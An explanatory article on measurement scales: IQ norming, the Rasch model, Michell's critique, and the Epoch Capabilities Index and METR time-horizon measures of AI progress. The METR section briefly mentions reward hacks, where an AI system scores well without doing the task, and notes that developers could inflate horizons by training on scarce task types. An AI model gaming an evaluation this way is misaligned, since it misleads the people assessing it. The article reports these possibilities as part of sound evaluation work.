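The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. IQ scales use an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 by convention, just as the number of degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water is a convention. If an age group averages 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 8, someone in that group with 62 points is 1.5 standard deviations above average and gets an IQ of 122.5.

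Many test makers now rank the people in the norm group and assign IQs that follow a bell curve. Someone who does better than 84% of the group gets 115, and someone who does better than 98% gets about 130. Any change to the raw scores that keeps people in the same order leaves their IQs unchanged, so the bell shape comes from the conversion and is not a finding about intelligence. IQs show how people rank within an age group, but they do not show that the difference in ability between 100 and 115 equals the difference between 115 and 130, or that someone with an IQ of 130 is 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

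The political scientist James Flynn found that Americans' average performance on IQ tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. When publishers set new norms, they set the new average to 100 again. A thermometer reset each year to read 100 at that year's average temperature would likewise be useful for comparing towns but would hide a change in climate.

*Statistics is not measurement* (Uher, 2025) compares test scores to the price of apples. A shopkeeper can trace the weight of apples to the kilogram, but their price depends on the market and exists for practical purposes. Uher argues that IQ scores are also useful numbers whose meaning depends on comparisons within a group, and that psychologists are wrong to treat them as measurements of something inside a person. The comparison fits norming well, but it is less clear that it fits models that separate a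 person's ability from the particular questions and group.

### The Rasch model

A pupil who answers eight of ten easy questions correctly may be less able than one who answers four of ten hard ones, so raw scores on different tests are hard to compare. *Item response theory* (IRT) deals with this by estimating the ability of people and the difficulty of questions together. Its simplest form is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

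P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

P is the probability that a person of ability a correctly answers an item of difficulty d. When a equals d, P is 50%. The table gives P for three people and three items.

| | Item with d = 0 | Item with d = 1 | Item with d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a = 0 | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Person with a = 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Person with a = 2 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The gap between two people in percentage points depends on the item, but the ratio of their *odds* of success, meaning P/(1 − P), is the same on every item. The person with a = 1 has 2.72 times the odds of the person with a = 0, whichever items they get.

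The Rasch model can compare the difficulty of test items without knowing people's abilities, even though each seems to be needed to find the other. Suppose that 300 pupils solved only the first of two items and 100 solved only the second. In the model, this ratio depends only on the two difficulties, because the pupils' abilities cancel out. The second item is therefore harder by log 3, or 1.1 units.

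One can test this by repeating the count separately for strong and weak pupils. If the ratio is about 3 to 1 in both groups, the model passes. If it is 9 to 1 in one group and 1 to 1 in the other, a single difficulty for each item can't explain the results. Like Regnault's comparisons, the test checks for agreement without requiring us to know anyone's true ability.

Under the model, if all the items are equally difficult, a rise from 40% to 50% corresponds to 0.41 units of ability, and a rise from 80% to 90% corresponds to 0.81. Each extra point therefore represents more ability near the top of a test than near the middle. These distances depend on the assumed curve, or link function. That dependence also matters for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for AI models built in a similar way.

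The zero is still a free choice, because adding the same number to every ability a and every difficulty d leaves the predictions unchanged. The equal spacing is also partly a choice. With α = exp(a) and δ = exp(d), the Rasch formula becomes P = α/(α + δ), which makes identical predictions. But a person whose α rises from 1 to 2 and then to 4 has made two equal steps in a and two unequal steps in α. As with Fechner and Stevens, one scale is the logarithm of the other.

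Other IRT models multiply a − d by a different number for each item, so that some items separate strong from weak pupils more sharply than others. These models often fit real tests better, but two items may no longer have an order of difficulty that holds for everyone. Suppose one item has a difficulty of 0 and a multiplier of 0.5, and another has a difficulty of 0.5 and a multiplier of 2. A pupil at a = −1 has a 38% chance of answering the first correctly and a 5% chance on the second, while a pupil at a = 2 has chances of 73% and 95%. The second item is harder for the weaker pupil and easier for the stronger one.

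### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that in all this work psychologists tried to measure attributes without first showing that they were quantitative. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, calls showing this the scientific task of measurement, and distinguishes it from the instrumental task of constructing ways to estimate how much of the attribute there is.

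An attribute can have an order without being a quantity. Length is a quantity because any two lengths have a difference, and these differences add up to further lengths. The mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions an attribute must meet to be a quantity in 1901, three years before Charles Spearman published the paper on general intelligence that many consider the start of *psychometrics*, the science of mental testing. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, complains that students of psychometrics still don't learn about Hölder's conditions. *Thorndike's Credo* traces this neglect to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's conviction that whatever exists must exist in some amount. Anyone who believes this has no reason to ask whether an ordered attribute is quantitative.

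Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calls psychometrics pathological in the specific sense that its practitioners accepted a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it, and then ignored this omission. Michell recommends a test based on *additive conjoint measurement*, a theory for detecting quantitative structure in data that show only order. The following invented example gives the percentage of correct answers from three groups of pupils on three items.

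| Group | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Middling | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Strong | 50 | 70 | 90 |

The order is perfect. Stronger groups do better on every item, and every group finds X hardest and Z easiest. Yet no set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table if success depends on a − d, whatever the shape of the rising curve that connects them. To see this, compare six of the cells in pairs:

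1. The middling group does better on X than the weak group does on Y (30 against 20), so a(middling) − d(X) is greater than a(weak) − d(Y).
2. The strong group does better on Y than the middling group does on Z (70 against 65), so a(strong) − d(Y) is greater than a(middling) − d(Z).
3. Adding these and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides makes a(strong) − d(X) greater than a(weak) − d(Z).
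4. The strong group should therefore do better on X than the weak group does on Z, but it scores 50 against 60.

Test results could thus have counted against the idea that ability is a quantity, or at least one that combines with difficulty by simple subtraction. Michell's complaint is therefore reasonable, because psychologists could have looked for such patterns before they assumed equal intervals. But real percentages contain random error, so a few contrary cells might be due to chance.

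Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) base their reply, *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, on this point. They accept that Michell's argument is relevant to classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus an error, but consider it largely irrelevant to IRT. In their view, IRT models use probabilities to deal with measurement error, not because researchers have stopped being critical. They also appeal to the Quine–Duhem thesis, which holds that an experiment always tests a group of assumptions together. An IRT model may fit badly because ability is not quantitative, because the items require several abilities, or because the curve has the wrong shape.

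Michell answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models. What an experiment tests depends on which assumptions the experimenter already accepts, so someone who accepts the model's other assumptions can test whether ability is quantitative. Both sides have a good point. The Rasch model makes predictions that can fail, but when they do, test makers commonly remove the items that don't fit or add another parameter to the model. The remaining items then fit partly because the test makers selected them for fitting.

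A further difficulty is that both scales depend on randomness in people's responses. If people always solved the items below their ability and always failed the ones above it, we could rank people and items from their answers but not measure the distances between them. The Rasch model derives these distances from how often people fail items below their ability, together with an assumption about the shape of this variation. Fechner's unit, the just noticeable difference, also depends on how inconsistent people's judgements are.

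### Quality of life

Medical researchers often want to know how a treatment affects patients' daily lives as well as their survival, so they use questionnaires about pain, mood and everyday activities. For physical activities, a Rasch model can work quite well, since most people who can run can also climb stairs, and most people who can climb stairs can wash themselves. Quality of life is harder to define because the same problem can affect people very differently. For example, a stiff finger may matter little to a runner but end a pianist's career.

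The meaning of a score can also change for a single patient. Suppose someone rates life at 7 out of 10 before losing a leg, and again at 7 two years later. Life may be as good as before, or the person may now judge it by different standards, a change researchers call *response shift*. When an old spirit thermometer no longer reached its mark in melting snow, people could compare it with other thermometers to confirm that the instrument had changed. But with these ratings the patient is both the instrument and the thing measured, and a change in what the patient values may be a real part of the recovery.

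Thermometer makers could standardize the meaning of temperature because people agreed to trust the instrument over their own sense of hot and cold. A person who finds a room cold at 25 degrees may be ill, but doesn't dispute the temperature. If researchers trusted a questionnaire score over patients' own judgments of how good their lives are, the score would no longer measure what they set out to learn. Better data on how patients answer would not settle whether independence should count for more than freedom from pain.

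Health authorities sometimes need one number anyway, such as when they compare the benefits of two drugs. One method is to describe a state of health to members of the public and ask how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is seven, the state's value is 0.7. The scale sets full health at 1 and death at 0, and states that people consider worse than death get negative values. National surveys have used this method with the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The worst state that the original version can describe got a value of about −0.59 in the British survey and about −0.11 in the American survey. The surveys differed in their details, but even identical surveys could give different values without either public being wrong.

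## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one scale from many benchmarks

Item response theory lets an examiner compare two pupils who sat different tests, as long as enough other pupils sat both. People who evaluate AI models face a harder version of this problem, because their tests stop being useful. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score near its maximum, so it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this tends to happen within one to three years. Evaluators then need a harder benchmark, on which older models would score close to zero. For example, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, can't show whether OpenAI's o3 is better than its predecessor o1, since both would get almost everything right. GPT-2 and the first GPT would both get nothing right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so their scores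 wouldn't reflect GPT-2's improvement. A long record of progress therefore has to be assembled from benchmarks that each cover a short period and share no common unit.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its five authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work. Epoch now uses the same method to publish regularly updated scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

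### The formula

The method predicts the score of each model on each benchmark from three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic curve of the Rasch model, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α sets how fast scores rise as models improve. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if α is 1 and 88% if α is 2. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a large α, because a model that can do one of them can do most.

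Each item here is a whole benchmark instead of a single question, so the roughly 16,000 questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU enter as one average score. Ho and colleagues did this because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

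### How overlap connects the benchmarks

Nobody knows C, D or α at the start. An invented example with three models shows how overlapping results supply all of them.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 5% |
| Q | 88% | 50% |
| R | no result | 82% |

1. Give the easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A score of 50% then puts P at 0, and a score of 88% puts Q at 2.
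2. Q scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so the difficulty of that benchmark is also 2.
3. P is 2 units below this difficulty and scores 5%, a height the logistic curve reaches at −2.94. The slope of the hard benchmark is therefore 2.94 / 2, or 1.47.
4. The curve reaches 82% at 1.52, so R is 1.52 / 1.47, or about 1 unit, above the hard benchmark. Its capability is 3.

R is now 3 units above P on the scale, even though nobody ran it on the easy benchmark. The formula also predicts that R would score about 95% on that benchmark, which somebody could check by running the test.

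Real scores never fit together this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for large values. The fit has 253 free numbers: 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two that the researchers had to set themselves.

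The scores determine neither a zero nor a unit for the scale. Adding 5 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix two parameters, and they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 2.65.

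The public index converts the original fit to numbers that are easier to read. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the original fit, so one unit equals roughly 24 index points. The models serve as fixed points, as melting ice and steam do for a thermometer. Epoch AI lists no margin of error for either model because their scores are set by definition.

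The other scores can change when the data change, even if the models don't. Meta's LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, scored 91.4 in an earlier list from Epoch AI and 96.0 in the list of September 2026. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the first list and trailed it by a quarter of a point in the second. These shifts are within Epoch's margins of error, but the temperature of melting ice doesn't change when someone measures the temperature of something else.

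### Whether one number is enough

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully describes what an AI model can do, but they wanted to see how much one could capture. The predicted scores accounted on average for 71% of the variation in the real scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and for 81% on benchmarks with more than 40.

The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, two numbers per model explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. The second, which its discoverer named "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision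 and mathematics.

The nearest equivalent to Regnault's comparability test is to vary the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale a hundred times, dropping a random subset of benchmarks each time. The estimated yearly growth in the best models' capability stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the refits, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included. Replacing WinoGrande as the anchor also made little difference.

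To look for signs that developers tune their models to particular tests, they also compared nine benchmarks on which AI companies publish results with ten that the companies don't report, all from 2024 or later. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is two or three months of progress, and about one in five random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap as large. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few benchmarks the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

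Capability scores also closely track METR's time horizon, a measure based on how long tasks take people. This gives the index some support from outside its own data, though both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Growth, and a bend in 2024

From 2023 on, the best available models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This equals 13 index points a year, and a straight line at this rate has fit the scores well so far. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later, a pace of about 15 points a year.

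A single line may not be the best description of the whole period. When Ho and colleagues let the slope change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a 1.95-fold increase. They tested the method on artificial histories in which they knew whether growth had accelerated. It usually detected a true doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none, so a result like this is little more than a reason to investigate further.

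In a closer analysis in April 2026, Epoch compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Two separate straight lines predicted best, one for *reasoning models*, which are trained to produce a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. By September 2026, the slopes were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. The first, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the acceleration that Ho and colleagues found. In Epoch's list, record-setting non-reasoning models gained only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5. The margins of error on these scores are several points wide, so this is only weak evidence that non-reasoning models also began improving faster.

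### Getting more from the same computation

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computation, and partly because better methods get more out of the same amount. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues wrote

C = k log F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations in training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. It averaged 0.168, so doubling the computation adds about 0.12 units of capability. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying the computation by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

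This figure is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. By the central estimates, better methods account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units that models gain each year.

Measuring efficiency requires fewer assumptions than measuring speed. If a new model matches an old one with a sixth of the computation, methods have improved sixfold at that level, whether or not the steps of the capability scale are equal. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose capabilities lay within 0.3 units of each other and measured how fast the computation fell within each group. Their estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The groups were too wide for this purpose, because by their own value of k a gap of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in computation, but narrower groups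 would have contained too few models.

### What the link function decides

Claims about how fast AI capability is improving need a scale with equal steps, and the index gets those steps from the logistic curve. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The logistic curve reaches these scores at −1, 0 and 2, so the step from 27% to 88% is three times the step from 27% to 50%. Other curves that rise from 0 to 100% would put the models in the same order but space them differently. The complementary log-log curve, 1 − exp(−exp(x)), leaves 0 slowly and approaches 100% fast, while its mirror image, exp(−exp(−x)), leaves 0 fast and approaches 100% slowly.

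| Link function | Step from 27% to 50% | Step from 27% to 88% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.91 | 2.4 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0 and 100% | 0.23 | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 2.99 | 3.0 |
| Mirror image of complementary log-log | 0.64 | 2.33 | 3.7 |

Only the ratios between the steps matter, because the unit is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues tried the straight line in place of the logistic curve, and the two predicted held-out scores almost equally well, accounting for 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation. Their data therefore don't establish whether the second step is 2.7 or 3 times the first.

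The choice of curve matters most near the ends. A rise from 1% to 2% counts for as much as a rise from 33% to 50% under the logistic curve, but only a seventeenth as much under the straight line. The choice has fairly little effect on a model with middling scores on several benchmarks, since all the curves are nearly straight in the middle. It has more effect on the newest models and the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of recent benchmarks, because few models yet score well on them and most results lie on the flat part of the curve.

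In a 2026 critique of AI capability scales, Gregory Lewis grants that changing the curve would leave the overall picture much the same. He also found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the plain ranking of the models. The broad trend holds under almost any reasonable curve, but it would also hold if the scale contained no information about distances. Ranks rise by one with each new record, so a company could make them rise faster by releasing a model in ten small steps instead of one large one.

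### Benchmarks made for the models they measure

Lewis's main objection is that the fit measures models using benchmarks that those models helped shape. Designers choose tasks that current models partly fail, because a test that every model passes, or every model fails, is useless. If capability grew steadily while each new benchmark separated models more sharply than the last, scores on the new benchmarks would rise sharply even though the pace of progress had not changed.

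The slope α is meant to prevent this mistake. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a rise from 27% to 50% counts for half a unit instead of a whole one. But if the true slope is 2 and the fit puts it at 1.5, every gain on that benchmark comes out a third too large. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty that holds the fitted numbers down. The fit can tell steeper benchmarks from faster progress only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness, and there is little reason to think that a mathematics contest and a test of computer use do so exactly.

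The subject matter of the benchmarks also changed. Many of the new ones in 2024 tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. If general capability means whatever the benchmarks have in common, its meaning shifted slightly after 2024, towards the strengths of the newest models. Lewis concludes that the bend in the curve may come from the models or from the tests.

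The best models' scores can't show by themselves whether progress sped up in 2024 or the scale is stretched above 137, because they pass through each level only once. Epoch's line climbs by 6 points a year up to about 137, and by 14 points a year above it. If each point above 137 stood for three sevenths as much capability as a point below, capability would have grown at the same rate throughout. Slower developers, which reached 137 months or years after OpenAI, offer a way to distinguish the two explanations. If the scale is stretched, their scores should start rising faster at 137, whatever the date, whereas if the whole field sped up, their scores should have started rising faster in 2024, whatever their level. Epoch's list contains enough models for a rough test, though the margins of error are wide.

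Existing work offers some replies to Lewis. Ho and colleagues found that growth hardly changed when they dropped benchmarks at random. Because all of those benchmarks came from the same design process, this answers only the worry that one or two odd tests produced the trend. Epoch went further in April 2026. It treated release dates in several ways, including one that removes the effect of more frequent releases, and reached the same conclusion with each. It also repeated the analysis on other measures and found acceleration in both METR's time horizon and an index it built from individual mathematics questions.

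A fourth measure, the WeirdML benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, and one straight line fitted the whole period best. Lewis would expect this, because a single benchmark's axis can't change direction partway through. Epoch's explanation is that recent training has not targeted WeirdML's conditions, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data also included only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a modest acceleration.

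Epoch warns that the measures that show an acceleration are all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. The most defensible reading is that progress on this kind of task sped up in 2024. It is uncertain how much of the factor of two is due to the models, and there is little evidence of a similar change on other kinds of task.

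### Twice as fast at Anthropic, steady on the public index

By late 2026 people were using indices like this to judge whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic keeps a version for its own models, the AECI. According to the page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI uses the same statistical method as the ECI and combines public and internal benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal benchmarks overlap so little with the public ones that AECI scores don't translate directly into Epoch's.

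METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied on the AECI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had access to internal data for about eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR described this as "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

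METR estimated that progress in capabilities on well-specified tasks in general had sped up by a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

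The factor of 1.9 depends on the spacing of the index, though not on its zero or unit. If each point in the range that Anthropic's models crossed after October 2025 represents half as much capability as a point in the range below it, there was no acceleration. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover this possibility, because it was calculated with the scale held fixed.

An earlier estimate from Anthropic was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic had put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. One such jump within a year would make that year's growth 1.4 times the usual rate, without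 any lasting acceleration. The unreleased models are evidence against this explanation, because their scores continue to rise steeply after the jump.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check on the figure. Anthropic's best released model gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then gained 22.4 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. But no Claude model had beaten Fable 5 in Epoch's list by the start of September 2026, and extending the second period to that date lowers the factor to 1.3. Part of the gain was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 was more than 3 points behind the best model of its time. The best score from any company followed Epoch's straight line throughout, with no second bend after October 2025.

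Nobody outside Anthropic can say for certain why the two indices differ. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's comes more from mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely, arguing that coding matters more for automating AI research. This is a good reason to prefer Anthropic's index for that purpose, but it also implies that the two indices measure somewhat different things.

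METR's factor of 1.9 and Epoch's straight line can both be right. METR's figure describes one company and includes models it had not released, while Epoch's line follows the best released model from any company. Companies can also improve at different speeds. In Epoch's list, Anthropic's best score rose by more than 15 points between September 2025 and June 2026, while Google's rose by only 4 between November 2025 and August 2026. But because the two indices use different benchmarks, progress that looks steady on one might speed up or slow down on the other. Comparing the speeds properly would require scores for the same models on both indices, including the unreleased models on which METR's figure partly depends. With the underlying scores, an outsider could also refit Anthropic's index with a different link function and see whether the factor changed from 1.9 to, say, 1.5 or 2.5. KSL's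 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, and defended them because the details could help competitors go faster.

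## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by human working time

A score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores on the index. METR instead measures AI ability in human working time, a unit people already understand. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, which means that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes.

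The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though people often mistake it for the length of time a system can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system might finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

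Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this approach capability anchoring and mention that the Lexile Framework had already done something similar for reading ability. Anchoring limits METR to tasks for which it has human times, while Epoch can combine dozens of existing benchmarks. It also doesn't solve the problem of spacing, because timing people shows that one task takes them twice as long as another, but not how much harder the longer task is for an AI system.

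### Timing people and scoring machines

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours. The last seven were research engineering problems of about eight hours each. These examples show the range:

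| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Infer a conversion rule from examples and write a script that applies it | 56 minutes |
| Write code for graphics processors that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster | 8 hours |

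METR pays contractors to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. About four people typically try each task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which suits a scale measured in doublings. If three successful attempts take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70.

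The AI system gets the instructions as a prompt, along with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR runs the system six times on each task, and a program scores the results. Some tasks allow partial scores, so METR sets a threshold for success. Reviewers also look for *reward hacks*, where a system gets a good score without doing the task.

### Turning success rates into minutes

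For each system, METR fits a curve to these successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, and the first logarithm is natural. The parameter α is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. This is the logistic curve of the Rasch model, except that the Rasch model estimates each item's difficulty from the answers, while METR uses the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

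Take a system with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6:

1. A 50% chance means even odds, so p/(1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Then log₂(t) = 3.6 / 0.6 = 6, and the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes.
2. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Then log₂(t) = (3.6 − 1.386) / 0.6 = 3.69, and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes.

The same curve gives a chance of success for tasks of any length:

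| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 86% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, close to what Kwa and colleagues found for real systems. METR fits only two free numbers per system, so it cannot estimate the two horizons separately. As a result, METR (2026) points out, a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system gets better at long tasks. Suppose the example system improves on tasks of several hours, and the new fit gives α = 3.2 and β = 0.5. Its 50% horizon rises from 64 to 84 minutes, but its 80% horizon drops from 12.9 to 12.4 minutes, even if it does just as well on short tasks as before.

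Many users would prefer a horizon at a 99% success rate, since few employers want a worker who fails half their tasks. In the example, that horizon would be 19 seconds. METR doesn't report it because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

An AI system can succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running the same task again therefore adds less information than running a new one.

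### From 50 minutes to a working week

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best systems, at about 50 minutes. Across 13 systems released since 2019, the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR did not use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the steady growth is an empirical finding. If this growth continued, systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Even a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift those dates by only about two years, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

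In January 2026, METR replaced the task set with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring had errors.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
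| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The two versions cover mostly the same AI systems, but the estimated growth since 2023 rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR reused its old figures for the earliest systems. Still, because horizons are given in familiar units like minutes, it is easy to forget that they also depend on the choice of tasks.

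The larger set soon became too easy. METR needs tasks that a system mostly fails in order to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the previous record, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. METR (2026) then corrected a mistake in its statistical fit, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but changed older ones less. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

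A developer could also raise a system's horizon without improving the system in general if there are few tasks of a given length. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the original version had only six tasks between 2 and 4 hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests could raise a system's horizon noticeably, though nobody has shown that a company did this.

METR released a new version on November 20, 2026, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6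 months. That is tenfold growth per year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

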